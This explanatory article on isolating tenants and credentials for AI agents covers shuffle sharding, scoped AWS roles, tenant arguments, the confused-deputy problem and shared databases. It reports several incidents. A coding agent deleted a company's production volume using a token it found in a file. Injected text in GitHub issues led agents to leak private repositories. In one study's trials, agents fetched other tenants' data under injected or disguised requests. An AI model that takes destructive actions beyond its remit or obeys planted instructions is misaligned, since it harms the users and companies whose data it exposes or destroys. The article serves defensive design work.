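The difference grows with more copies of each customer's data. With four stores per customer there are 70 combinations, and only 1 customer in 70 loses all four copies when four stores fail. But an agent that can read four of the eight stores can read the data of 69 of the 70 groups, missing only the customers whose data is on exactly the other four. When there are many more stores than copies, an agent that can read as many stores as each customer has copies reaches more customers than it would under fixed groups, by a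 factor of roughly the number of copies. With 100 stores and two copies, an agent that can read two stores can read the data of about 4% of customers under shuffle sharding and 2% under fixed pairs.

Shuffle sharding reduces the average loss when one customer's requests cause the failure, because those requests always hit both of that customer's stores. With fixed pairs, a quarter of customers then lose service, compared with 1 in 28 under shuffle sharding. When two of the eight stores fail at random, both arrangements lose an average of 1 customer in 28. Shuffle sharding loses 1 in 28 every time, while fixed pairs lose a quarter of customers one time in seven.

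AWS developed the method for Route 53, its domain name service, to contain floods of malicious traffic. AWS assigns each domain to four of 2,048 virtual name servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations, and ensures that no two domains share more than two servers. The overlap is harmless there because name servers give their records to anyone who asks.

Documentation for other software uses the word "isolate" in the same sense. Grafana's *Isolate tenant workflows using shuffle sharding* calls the method a resource-management technique for separating tenants' workloads. Cortex's *Shuffle Sharding* says the method is meant to make outages smaller and to stop one misbehaving tenant, such as one that uses up the memory, from affecting the rest. These aims don't include keeping tenants' data secret from an agent that can read a whole store.

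AWS says engineers can use shuffle sharding within a cell but not across cells, because cells should not share state. If the agent can already access every customer in its cell, overlapping shards within the cell do not expose any other customers.

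## Giving each cell its own credentials

A cell limits an agent instance only if the services the agent calls reject its credentials for anything in another cell. Each cell therefore needs credentials that work only there, and software, rather than the model, must choose the right ones for every request.

### One request, step by step

Suppose each hotel in a booking system is a cell, and a receptionist in Lyon asks the agent to move a guest's reservation from Friday to Saturday.

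When the receptionist logged in, the company's login service verified who they were and issued a signed token that names them and their hotel. Changing the hotel's name in the token makes the signature invalid. In an example from AWS, the login service adds an employee's department to the token in a form that AWS's credential service can copy onto the credentials it issues.

Ordinary software then reads the hotel from the token and looks up that hotel's cell. It ignores any hotel name in the conversation, because the name could have come from a planted instruction. Next, a credential service issues a temporary credential that opens only the Lyon hotel's records and expires after, say, an hour.

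The model writes a tool call with the booking number and the new date. A separate program, the tool server, attaches the credential and sends the request to the database. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* describes a design in which the tool server also obtains the credential. The agent's software identifies the customer to the tool server, which then requests access to that customer's resources.

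Finally, the database checks the credential before it changes anything. If a hidden instruction has made the model enter the number of a booking in Nice, which the credential doesn't cover, the database rejects the change, even though the request came from a legitimate user through the normal tool.

Every service that might receive the credential has to make this check. In October 2026, an attacker stole a credential from the servers that prepare customers' software to run on Railway, the cloud platform that PocketOS used. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), Railway intended the credential only for that work, but the internal system that scheduled the work treated anyone holding it as a trusted client. The attacker used that system to read records of other customers' builds, including some of the settings in which customers keep passwords and keys.

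### Narrowing a role on AWS

AWS can issue such credentials without a separate role for each cell. A program takes on a role by sending an AssumeRole request. It can attach a session policy, a list of permissions that applies only to the temporary credential AWS returns. According to AWS, that credential allows only what both the role and the session policy allow.

| Request | Role | Session policy for Lyon | Result |
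|---|---|---|---|
| Change a booking in Lyon | Allows | Allows | Accepted |
| Change a booking in Nice | Allows | Does not allow | Refused |
| Delete Lyon's backups | Does not allow | Allows | Refused |

The session policy is optional, so a program that assumes the role without one gets all of R, which here includes every hotel's bookings. In AWS's sample code, the agent's own program sends the AssumeRole request. If the agent can also run arbitrary commands in the same environment, an attacker who steers it could repeat the request without the session policy. A company can prevent this by letting only a separate program assume the role. It can also create one role per cell and let each instance assume only its own, which removes the need for a session policy but means maintaining many more roles.

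AWS also warns about the role under which the agent itself runs. AgentCore Runtime, its service for hosting agents, gives each agent an execution role, whose permissions apply to everything the agent does. A company cannot use the runtime's settings to narrow that role for individual calls. If one runtime serves 20 hotels and its execution role can read all their bookings, then every request has access to all 20 hotels' bookings, whoever sent it. AWS recommends using the execution role only for things every operation needs, such as writing logs, and obtaining a narrowed credential whenever a tool needs customer data.

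Developers who use a ready-made coding assistant, such as Kiro or Claude Code, cannot add session policies to its requests. The assistant uses whatever credentials the developer has configured, often the developer's own. AWS suggests creating a narrower role for the assistant and attaching a permission boundary, which is a limit set by the security team. As with session policies, the assistant can then do only what both the role and the boundary allow.

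AWS also labels requests that pass through the tool servers it operates, so a rule can stop an agent from deleting things while still letting a developer delete them with the same role. However, most coding assistants can also run shell commands, and the rule doesn't stop deletions made that way because they bypass the tool server and carry no label. A role without permission to delete prevents deletions either way, which is why AWS advises companies to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, and to choose permissions by how much harm they would allow.

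### A separate identity for the agent

An agent that uses an employee's credentials inherits the employee's permissions, as Kiro reportedly did, and appears in the logs under the employee's name. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent. Roles intended for people should refuse agents, and an organisation-wide policy should also block agents from using those roles, in case someone misconfigures one. AWS also advises against sharing one identity among several agents, because investigators then cannot tell which agent did what.

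An agent with its own credentials still acts for someone, so in one of AWS's designs a single token identifies the agent as its holder and the receptionist as the person it is acting for. A service that receives the token can require both to have permission. If the receptionist may issue refunds but the agent may not, the agent cannot issue one on the receptionist's behalf. If the agent may work for any hotel but the receptionist only for Lyon, the request is limited to Lyon. This check does not narrow the request to one hotel when the user has access to several.

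Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access company Immuta, argues for the same separation in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He would trust agents less than the people they work for, because an agent may finish a task in a way nobody considered when granting its permissions. He also notes that if a log records only that a service account opened sensitive data, it is unclear who authorised the access or why. Immuta has a commercial interest in stricter access rules, but a token naming both the agent and the person it works for would address his complaint.

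### Where to keep the credential

An agent that can run commands can usually read the files and environment variables on its machine. NordLayer observed a coding assistant doing this and retrieving every password it could find. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a leak but remain usable until they expire. Keeping the credential on the tool server, on a different machine from the agent, is safer. For example, the agent can ask the server to move booking 4471 to Saturday and receive a confirmation without the credential ever entering its environment.

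Moving the credential also limits which operations the agent can request. The database might accept a deletion with that credential, but if the tool server only offers a function for changing dates, the agent can't request a deletion. It can still misuse that function, for example by moving all of Lyon's bookings to the wrong day.

The credential should not be on the same physical or virtual machine as the agent, even if it is outside the agent's sandbox. In the October attack on Railway, the intruder partly escaped the isolation around a build and read files on the virtual machine running it. One of those files led to the stolen credential.

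For outside services such as an online calendar, AWS offers a vault that stores access tokens separately for each agent and user. An agent working for one user cannot fetch another user's tokens, so a compromised agent could leak only the tokens of the user it is working for. This protection fails if the vault itself, which all the cells share, is compromised.

### Revoking one cell's access

If the Lyon instance starts behaving strangely, staff can revoke its credential and leave the other hotels' instances running. They must also stop the credential service from issuing new ones for that cell, or the instance will get a replacement with its next request.

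On AWS, cutting off one cell's access is harder if all cells share one role. Removing a permission from the role removes it from every credential issued from it, which would stop every hotel's agent. To avoid this, a company can have its software label each credential with the name of its cell. This label, called a session tag, stays on the credential until it expires. An administrator can then add a rule that refuses requests with Lyon's tag. With a separate role for each cell, the administrator only has to change Lyon's role.

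Revocation may also take time. Railway says in its instructions for agents that deleting one of its API tokens takes effect immediately. But when a user withdraws an application's access, the tokens the application already holds may work for up to an hour, although it can't renew them. AWS points out that an agent can make thousands of requests in seconds. So revocation is useful against an intrusion that lasts for hours, but it will rarely stop a single deletion.

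Staff also need to know which credentials an attacker has. Railway replaced the stolen build credential about ten hours after the attacker first broke in. The next day, after the attacker had moved through several systems, Railway invalidated every user's sessions and tokens. With separate credentials, a company can limit revocation to one cell, but only if its logs can show that the attacker stayed there.

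### The PocketOS deletion

The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live data on Friday 24 April 2026. Some reports give the date as the 25th, when the founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It tried to fix the credential problem in staging by using the token it had found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane says both Cursor's standing instructions and his project's rules were supposed to prevent such actions.

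On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had their reservations. The latest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane blamed Railway's tokens as well as the agent. He wrote that the tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each had full control. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave the company's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that Railway had tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's area within Railway) and for one project, and that project tokens could be limited to a single environment. PocketOS had used an account token, the broadest kind.

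A version of Railway's *Public API Reference* from before the incident describes project tokens that work in only one environment, which supports Railway on this point. But it lists no token limited to particular operations, such as changing domains, so Crane was right about that. Abdelwahab also concedes that it wasn't obvious which kind of token to choose when creating one. According to Railway's *Public API*, selecting "No workspace" creates a token for the entire account, although the label sounds like the most restricted choice.

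A narrower token might not have saved the database. Crane needed the token to manage domains, presumably those of the live service. If a project token for production could do that, it could probably have deleted the production volume too, since Railway lists no way to limit a token by operation. It would have helped to keep any token that worked in production away from the agent in staging.

Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that he and Cooper both said it took 30 minutes once Cooper became involved. Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back. Articles that describe a lasting loss, such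 as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, appeared before the recovery.

### The widest credential in the cell

The division between staging and production failed at PocketOS because the agent could read a file containing a token for the whole account. Policies on a single credential combine by intersection, so each one can only reduce what the credential allows. Permissions from separate credentials combine by union, so an instance that can find three credentials with permissions A, B and C has A ∪ B ∪ C. If one of those credentials covers every cell, the limits on the other two make no difference.

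Checking only the credential a company issued for the task doesn't show everything an instance can access. The company also has to look for forgotten credentials in files, environment variables, saved logins and the project's history. An instance that starts in a fresh environment containing only what the task needs is easier to check than one on a developer's laptop.

Railway also offers a connection for agents that stores no token on the user's machine and lets the user select which projects the agent may access. But for a coding agent working in a user's terminal, Railway recommends its command-line program, which saves a login session on that machine. An agent that can run the program can use the session, and perhaps read it. How safe this is depends on what the user's login can reach, which may be everything if the user administers the live service.

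### Backups beyond the credential's reach

Crane quoted a line in Railway's documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Such backups help if someone corrupts a few records, but not if an agent deletes the volume. In Abdelwahab's somewhat different account, the deletion also hid the backups, so they looked unavailable, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer. Cooper mentioned both kinds to ABC News but did not say which his engineers used. Either way, a usable copy survived because the agent's token could not destroy it. PocketOS needed Railway's help to restore the copy, so the recovery took more than a day.

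Eight months before the incident, Railway (2025) had introduced a 48-hour grace period during which users could restore a deleted volume. It applied to deletions in the dashboard, but the older API that the agent used still deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to that API, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) explains, and began to delay the deletion of backups. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given it enough time to restore the volume.

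A delay of this kind does not stop an agent with the database's password from deleting or altering every record while the volume stays in place, and the company would then need a backup from before the change. The delay also gives no protection if the agent's credential can cancel it or erase the volume permanently.

A safer arrangement lets the cell's credential add new backups but not change or delete old ones. The permission to delete them belongs to a role that no agent instance can assume, preferably in another cloud account. Each cell also needs its own backups, since restoring a shared backup to repair the Lyon hotel's bookings would undo the latest changes at every other hotel.

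## Who chooses the customer when an agent may serve several

The receptionist in Lyon has access to one hotel, so ordinary software can read that hotel from the login token and issue a credential for it alone. But a manager may run three hotels, and a software company's own support agent may be able to open every customer's records. In the most common design, the model then decides which customer each request concerns.

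### The tenant argument

In the design that Baig and colleagues call overwhelmingly common, the caller names the tenant in each request. For example, a tool that lists reservations takes a hotel's ID as an argument. The server looks up the caller's entitlement and returns the reservations if that hotel is included. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

This suits ordinary programs. When a manager chooses Lyon from a menu on a booking website, the site's code copies Lyon's ID into the request, and text in a guest's email can't change what that code does. The server's check only has to stop people who tamper with requests, such as a receptionist who replaces the Lyon ID with the one for Nice.

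Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024. An MCP server gives the model a list of tools and their arguments to choose from. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with conventional interfaces between programs, where developers decide which requests to make.

Suppose a manager of hotels in Lyon, Nice and Lille asks an agent to summarise Lyon's email, and one message contains an instruction to fetch Nice's bookings. If the model follows that instruction, it enters Nice's ID, and the server finds Nice in the manager's entitlement and returns the bookings. The check worked correctly, but the server could not detect that the manager had asked only about Lyon.

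Baig and colleagues express the agent's reach in this design as a formula:

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for every tenant t in E(p)

Here p is the caller, E(p) is the caller's entitlement, Rows(t) is the set of tenant t's records, and ⋃ combines those sets. An attacker who steers the agent can therefore read the records of every tenant in the entitlement, whichever one the task concerns. The receptionist's entitlement covers only Lyon, so the check is enough. The manager's entitlement exposes three hotels, and a support agent with one credential for 200 customers exposes all 200. The attacker may reach less than this, because the tools may not offer every record.

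### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something the computer can run, and users could tell it which file to put debugging information in.

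The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write the debugging information to that file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

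According to Hardy, the compiler couldn't simply check the file name, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and some users might have had a legitimate reason to write to its directory. The engineers added a way for the compiler to state whether it was using its own permission or the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of permission.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it, because knowing the file's name would no longer be enough.

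An agent with a tenant argument is in much the same position as the compiler. The hotel ID is only a name, and the permission comes from a credential that covers more than the task needs. But engineers can rewrite a compiler so that it always uses the right permission. Baig and colleagues argue that nobody can do this reliably with a language model, which they call a stochastic deputy. They define one by three conditions:

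- It has authority over more than the current request needs, and it chooses which part to use.
- Its choice comes from a process that does not guarantee a correct result, so the same input can lead to different choices.
- Instructions and data reach it through the same channel, so anyone who can put text where it reads can compete with the user.

Engineers cannot fix the problem by teaching the model to check whose authority it is using, because the channel is shared. They also cannot rule out a failure by testing, since the choice of customer can vary.

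David C similarly suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and using safeguards that don't depend on a model to limit what it can do. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had read a guest's email could then do only what the guest could do. This would stop the agent from opening Nice's records because of the email, but it would also stop it from doing most of the work a manager wants done after reading email.

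### The GitHub case

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, and one account can own many public and private ones. Tools on GitHub's MCP server take the repository's name as an argument, so a repository corresponds to a hotel in the booking system.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), the security company Invariant Labs showed how an outsider could gain access to private repositories. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. They posted an issue containing hostile instructions on the public repository, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues there.

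The agent read the issue, opened the private repositories and published what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, including the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The application asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose to always allow them. One demonstration shows that such a leak is possible, but not how often the attack would work.

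Invariant Labs says the fault is not in the server's code, so GitHub cannot fix it alone by changing the server. That is true in that the server cannot tell whether the user wanted the agent to open a private repository. But GitHub can let users restrict access. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* lists least-privilege tokens among the ways to reduce the risk. Invariant Labs considers token-based permissions too rigid, because they can prevent an agent from doing legitimate work.

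The company's main suggestion is to limit each session to one repository. It published a sample rule that compares the repository and owner named in two tool calls and blocks the later call if they differ. Once the agent has read the hostile issue in the public Pacman repository, it can use only that repository and so can't reach private ones. The user doesn't have to choose a repository in advance, because the agent's first call sets it.

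The rule applies only to the tools on its list. A tool that searched all of a user's repositories without taking a repository name would have to be handled separately. The rule also leaves a broad token in place, so it fails if the agent can use that token in some other way. Invariant Labs sells the product that enforces the rule, which may partly explain why it prefers rules to narrower tokens, but the rule does address the attack the company demonstrated.

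GitHub (2025) announced two other measures that December. The server now removes hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. An optional lockdown mode withholds issues and comments on public repositories written by people who lack permission to change the code. Lockdown mode would have withheld the Pacman issue, but it would also withhold bug reports from ordinary users, which maintainers often want an agent to read. Neither measure limits which repositories the agent can open.

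A similar leak appeared in July 2026 in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs agents automatically on repository tasks. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma Security extracted private data by posting one issue on a public repository. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the issue was politely worded, and the researchers say no code change can fix the flaw.

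Configuration can still limit which repositories an agent can reach. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that these workflows cannot read other repositories by default and need a personal access token to do it. The vulnerable workflows therefore presumably had a token with wider access. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that restricts an agent to named repositories. The setting can narrow the access that the workflow's token allows but cannot widen it.

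### Taking the choice away from the model

Baig and colleagues propose removing the tenant argument. Their tool for listing reservations takes a status, a start date and a maximum number of results, but no hotel. Even an attacker who controls every word the model writes cannot specify another hotel, because the tool has no parameter for it. This resembles Hardy's remedy, in which a name alone gives no access.

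The server uses only the user's signed login token to determine which tenants' records it will return. During development, the team found that its code for reading the token accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals. Two user groups that looked different to an administrator could therefore have given access to the same hotel.

A layer below the tools then applies the scope to every query as a filter. If each tool's programmer had to add the filter, a system with 30 tools and 20 tables would have up to 600 places where someone could forget it, and a forgotten filter produces no error. The database can enforce the filter, or all queries can pass through one application module that adds it. A program that bypasses the module can read every customer's records, whereas a database that enforces the filter rejects the query. The company's live system uses the module because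 changing the production database needed separate approval. The filter slows some queries, depending on how the database is set up.

Supabase, which hosts databases for developers, offers a simpler version of the same idea. A developer can put a project's ID in the address that the agent uses to connect to Supabase's MCP server. The server then limits the agent to that project and switches off the tools that manage the whole account. Without this setting, Supabase says, the server can access all the developer's projects. Supabase recommends the setting but does not require it. The setting helps only if the agent cannot change the address or find a broader credential.

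Limiting an agent to one project also doesn't separate the customers within it. In Supabase's example, a customer writes instructions into a support ticket. A developer's agent reads the ticket, copies data from a sensitive table and posts it as a reply. If that table holds every customer's data, the attack works without leaving the project. Supabase therefore advises developers to connect the server to test data and not to give their own customers access to the server.

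### The 373 trials

Baig and colleagues tested how much the tenant argument matters in 373 trials with eight model configurations from five providers. In each trial, an agent was given a hotel task and tools that could read the company's booking data. It acted for a user who was authorized to access three hotels but was working on one. The researchers counted a leak when the server's log showed that a tool had returned another hotel's records, regardless of what the agent reported.

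The study compared three designs. The first had a tenant argument, which the server checked against the user's entitlement. The second added a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data and to ignore any text that said otherwise. The third had no tenant argument and took the hotel from the session.

There were also four kinds of request. Some were ordinary tasks, and in others the user made a plausible request for another hotel's figures, supposedly for a comparison. A third kind disguised that request as a system directive, and a fourth hid it in a guest note that the tool returned. The table shows how often agents leaked data when they had a tenant argument. Its last column shows the results with the standing instruction added.

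| Model | Plausible request | Fake system directive | Hidden in a guest note | Plausible request, with standing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

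When given the plausible request, agents tried to read another hotel's records in 26 of 41 trials, and the server granted all 26. Several agents noticed that the user might lack authorisation but supplied the data anyway. One gave the figures and asked the user to confirm their clearance in the same answer.

It is debatable whether these 26 cases were leaks. The user was entitled to all three hotels' data and had asked for it, and a real manager might well want such a comparison. But the cases show that the server had no grounds to refuse the requests, so the outcome depended on the model's choice. The guest note is closer to an outsider's attack. It succeeded in 9 of 66 trials, and all 9 were with Gemini.

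Without the tenant argument, agents could not name another hotel in a tool call, but data still leaked in 12 of 56 trials with the plausible request because agents could alter an unprotected record of their scope. Removing the argument therefore has to be combined with the signed token. The live system uses signed tokens, and its server refused all seven requests with missing, altered or corrupted credentials.

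The comparison changes two things at once. With the argument, the server accepted any of three hotels, and without it, the server used only the session's hotel. A server that kept the argument but accepted only the session's hotel would presumably have refused the same requests, so the narrower scope may account for most of the protection. Removing the argument would still give programmers one less thing to get wrong.

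The researchers also report no leaks in 108 trials that used the fake directive or the guest note with either of the other two designs. This adds little evidence, because they ran those trials only on Claude and the GPT-5.6 models, which had refused the same requests when the tenant argument was there. They did not test Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini this way, and both had obeyed the fake directive every time.

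The study is a preprint, and three of its four authors work for Fandaqah, the company whose hotel software they tested. It covers one system, and the samples are small, with only four trials each for the two smallest models. Outsiders can't check the production measurements against the original records, which the company keeps private. The small samples make the leak rates rough, but they don't affect the finding that a server will grant whatever its check allows, which follows from the design.

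### Whether better models would be enough

The results also give reasons to doubt that the redesign is necessary. The three GPT-5.6 models declined the plausible request in all 15 trials and refused all 30 of the more obvious attacks. Claude Opus 5 leaked in all 18 trials with the plausible request, but in none of 18 once it had the standing instruction. With that instruction, Claude and GPT-5.6 had no leaks in a combined 33 trials. A company that uses a recent model and writes one clear rule might reasonably conclude that it has solved the problem.

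Baig and colleagues reply that refusal varies between model releases. When they had tested only Anthropic's models, refusal looked like a strong defence. Results from the older OpenAI model and Gemini then suggested the opposite, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models gave different results from its older one. A company that switches provider or model can get a different failure rate without changing its own code. The 33 trials are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, and the rule works only while it stays in the prompt.

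Newer models did better within OpenAI's range, although GPT-5.4 mini is a small model and a poor basis for a trend. Invariant Labs also found that Claude 4 Opus obeyed a simple injection in 2025, while Claude Opus 5 resisted all 26 of the obvious ones in these tests, though the attacks were different. If models keep improving, the current model's failure rate will matter more than its predecessors'. But the researchers used the same wording throughout, and on Anthropic's own benchmark, attackers who could adapt did far better than those with a single attempt.

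The plausible request is a harder problem for this objection, because a better model might not know the right answer either. Whether the manager may see Nice's figures during a session about Lyon depends on the company's rules, which the request doesn't contain. GPT-5.6 avoided the leak by declining, but declining would have been wrong if the comparison was legitimate. Baig and colleagues make a similar point about software that detects injections, since a detector cannot give an ambiguous request authority. Refusals and detection can still reduce the number of attacks that reach the server, and Baig and colleagues recommend using detection alongside their design.

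### Entitlement and task

Baig and colleagues aim for a weaker guarantee than the protection in their test. They require that an agent never return records outside the user's entitlement, which for the manager permits Lyon, Nice and Lille, exactly the access their formula gives. They acknowledge that the design does not necessarily confine a session to the one hotel it concerns. The session in the test named a single hotel, but a live token that lists three would allow access to all three.

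Their design also lets an agent choose among several hotels when a tool must work on just one. Another tool first lists the hotels in the entitlement, the agent selects one, and the server checks the selection. If the model makes the choice, an injected instruction can influence the choice, just as it could influence the tenant argument.

A company can close this gap by having the manager choose the hotel in an ordinary menu before the agent starts. The login service then issues a token for that hotel alone. E(p) now contains one tenant, so the agent can reach only that hotel, even if a tool still has a tenant argument. However, the manager can't compare Lyon with Nice in the same session.

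The guarantee also covers only the records an agent reads. An agent that can change bookings needs the same limit on its changes, and the trials did not test such a limit. In Hardy's story, the company lost its billing records because the compiler could write to them, even though the compiler revealed nothing to the user.

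## Separate or shared machines, data and memory

Once ordinary software has chosen the Lyon hotel for a session, the tools should return only Lyon's records. But the agent instances for Lyon and Nice may run on the same computer, query the same database and save notes in the same store. Data can then pass between the hotels even when every request names the right one. A company can separate or share each of these parts, and the costs and dangers of sharing differ for each.

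### Silo, pool and bridge

Cloud engineers call resources dedicated to one tenant a silo, and resources shared by all tenants a pool. AWS's *SaaS partitioning models* describes a pooled database as one where all tenants' records are in the same tables and a partition key in each row shows which tenant it belongs to. A bridge combines silos and pools. In an example from AWS's *The bridge model*, all tenants use the same web servers, but each has its own application servers and storage.

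AWS rates the silo as the strongest form of isolation but also the most expensive and complex, and the pool as the weakest, cheapest and simplest. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) points out that if each tenant has its own copy of everything, costs grow with the number of tenants rather than with how much they use. For example, a small hotel's database server runs all night for a handful of bookings. A pool avoids this, and AWS's *Building multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* suggests it may be the only option for a company with many small tenants. However, a company that uses a pool has to test its access control more rigorously and do extra work to find out what each tenant costs.

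When a program in a silo looks up the wrong tenant, it usually gets an error because its credentials don't work there. In a pool, the same bug can return another tenant's data.

In May 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server so that customers could connect AI tools to their tasks and projects. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown one customer's data to users at another, and it took the server offline until 17 June. Asana said about 1,000 customers were affected. The bug was in the server itself, so it could expose data without an attacker or a misbehaving agent. If the server had used a separate credential for each customer, the bug would probably have caused errors instead of exposing data, unless it was in the code that picked the credential.

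A company can mix separate and shared resources in one system. AWS suggests giving premium customers their own agent, tools and memory while standard customers share theirs. In another AWS example, an agent that investigates security alerts does its reasoning on machines shared by all customers, but each customer has its own gateway to its email and other systems.

### Processes and files

Agent instances on one machine may be able to read each other's files. In trials by Baig and colleagues, the test software kept the files for all sessions in one directory. Some agents called the tool server with a neighbouring session's file, and some of those files came from the design that still had a tenant argument.

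Engineers commonly separate programs with containers. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but all the containers on a machine use the same kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can let a program in one container reach the others. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so an attacker who gets control of that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. MicroVMs need less memory and start faster than ordinary virtual machines, so it is practical to create one for each task.

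AWS does this in AgentCore Runtime, its service for hosting agents. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, every user session gets its own microVM with separate processing, memory and files. When the session ends, AWS destroys the microVM and clears its memory. A company can therefore run one agent for all its hotels without two hotels' sessions sharing a microVM. Two receptionists in Lyon also get separate microVMs, so the division is finer than the cell.

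A request joins a session by giving the session's ID, and AWS warns that AgentCore does not check which user a session belongs to. The company's own software has to keep that record. If it passed on any ID a browser sent, someone in Nice who had learned the ID of a Lyon session might be able to continue that session, with Lyon's data already in the conversation.

In August 2026, AWS added a second way to host agents, on ordinary cloud servers in the customer's account. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that this option is for agents that have outgrown the microVM sessions, which last at most eight hours. AWS states that agents on the same server share its files and are not isolated from each other. A company that moves its long-running agents to these servers therefore needs at least one server per cell to keep the same separation.

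### Network

Instances on one private network can send requests to every service on it, including internal ones that accept requests with too little checking, as Railway's build-scheduling system did. A company can give each cell its own network, where an instance can contact only its own database and the gateway to its tools.

AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* mentions customers whose regulations require traffic to stay inside a private network, and others who want to call the agent from their own cloud accounts. AWS lets a company serve both from the same agent by attaching a policy that specifies who may call it and under what conditions.

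Separate networks add routes and firewall rules to maintain. They also don't stop an instance from sending data to an address it is allowed to contact, as happened when Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files to Anthropic's own address. If the cells share a gateway, every instance must be able to reach it, so the gateway has to identify which cell each request comes from.

### A shared gateway

AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* presents a sample healthcare system in which small clinics pay for a basic tier and hospitals for a premium one. Each tier has its own agent, model, gateway and document store, which all tenants in that tier share.

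A doctor's signed login token names the tier and clinic. The agent runs in a microVM for that session. It looks up a patient by sending the gateway a request with the doctor's token and a header, a label that names the clinic. The gateway checks the token and passes the request to a small function, which reads the clinic from the header and obtains a temporary credential that opens only that clinic's records.

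The header is a weaker point because the agent's own software writes it, and AWS describes no step that checks it against the token. AWS treats the header as trustworthy because the gateway accepts only requests with a valid token. The model cannot normally change the header, but an attacker who ran code inside the microVM might be able to send a valid token for one clinic with a header naming another. Baig and colleagues avoid this by deleting any identity header that arrives from outside and reading the hotel from the token alone. In its general account of pooled designs, AWS also has the gateway take the tenant from the token.

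The sample has another rule that depends on the agent. Basic clinics may look up patients only between 8 am and 6 pm, and the gateway enforces this by checking the hour in the request. The agent is supposed to call a clock tool and enter the hour it returns. An injected instruction could lead the model to enter 10 at midnight, and the gateway would accept it. The gateway's own clock would be a better source for the hour.

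Clinics that share a gateway also share its capacity, so an agent stuck in a loop could slow the service for all of them. AWS recommends limiting each tenant's use of any shared component, including the model and the memory store.

### The database

A company with a separate database for each of its 200 hotels needs no filter to keep the hotels apart, but it has to update all 200 databases whenever the software changes. With a shared database, every query needs a condition such as "hotel = Lyon".

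In the live hotel system, the application module does this, but only for queries that pass through it. Baig and colleagues wrote the module to accept only queries from a component that always adds the condition, so passing in ordinary database commands causes an error.

Some databases, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server, can add the condition themselves, a feature called row-level security. The hotel company uses MySQL, which lacks it, so the researchers built a substitute from views. A view is a stored query that programs can read like a table. The application's account can read the views but not the tables behind them, and each view returns only rows for the hotels in the current session. This is weaker than row-level security in SQL Server, which can lock the list of hotels for as long as the connection lasts. In MySQL the application can change the list, so an attacker who could run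 commands on that connection could add a hotel.

#### Records that belong to two hotels

Filtering only the main table in a query can expose other tenants' data through linked tables. A request for Lyon's reservations usually also fetches guests' details from a second table, which the filter on reservations does not restrict. In the hotel system, the guest table works as a shared registry, so a returning guest's booking in Lyon may point to a record that Nice created. Baig and colleagues checked all the links between tables and found that about two fifths crossed from one tenant to another at least once. The worst link crossed in 15.72% of rows, and every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Another link from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so programmers can't guess which links are dangerous.

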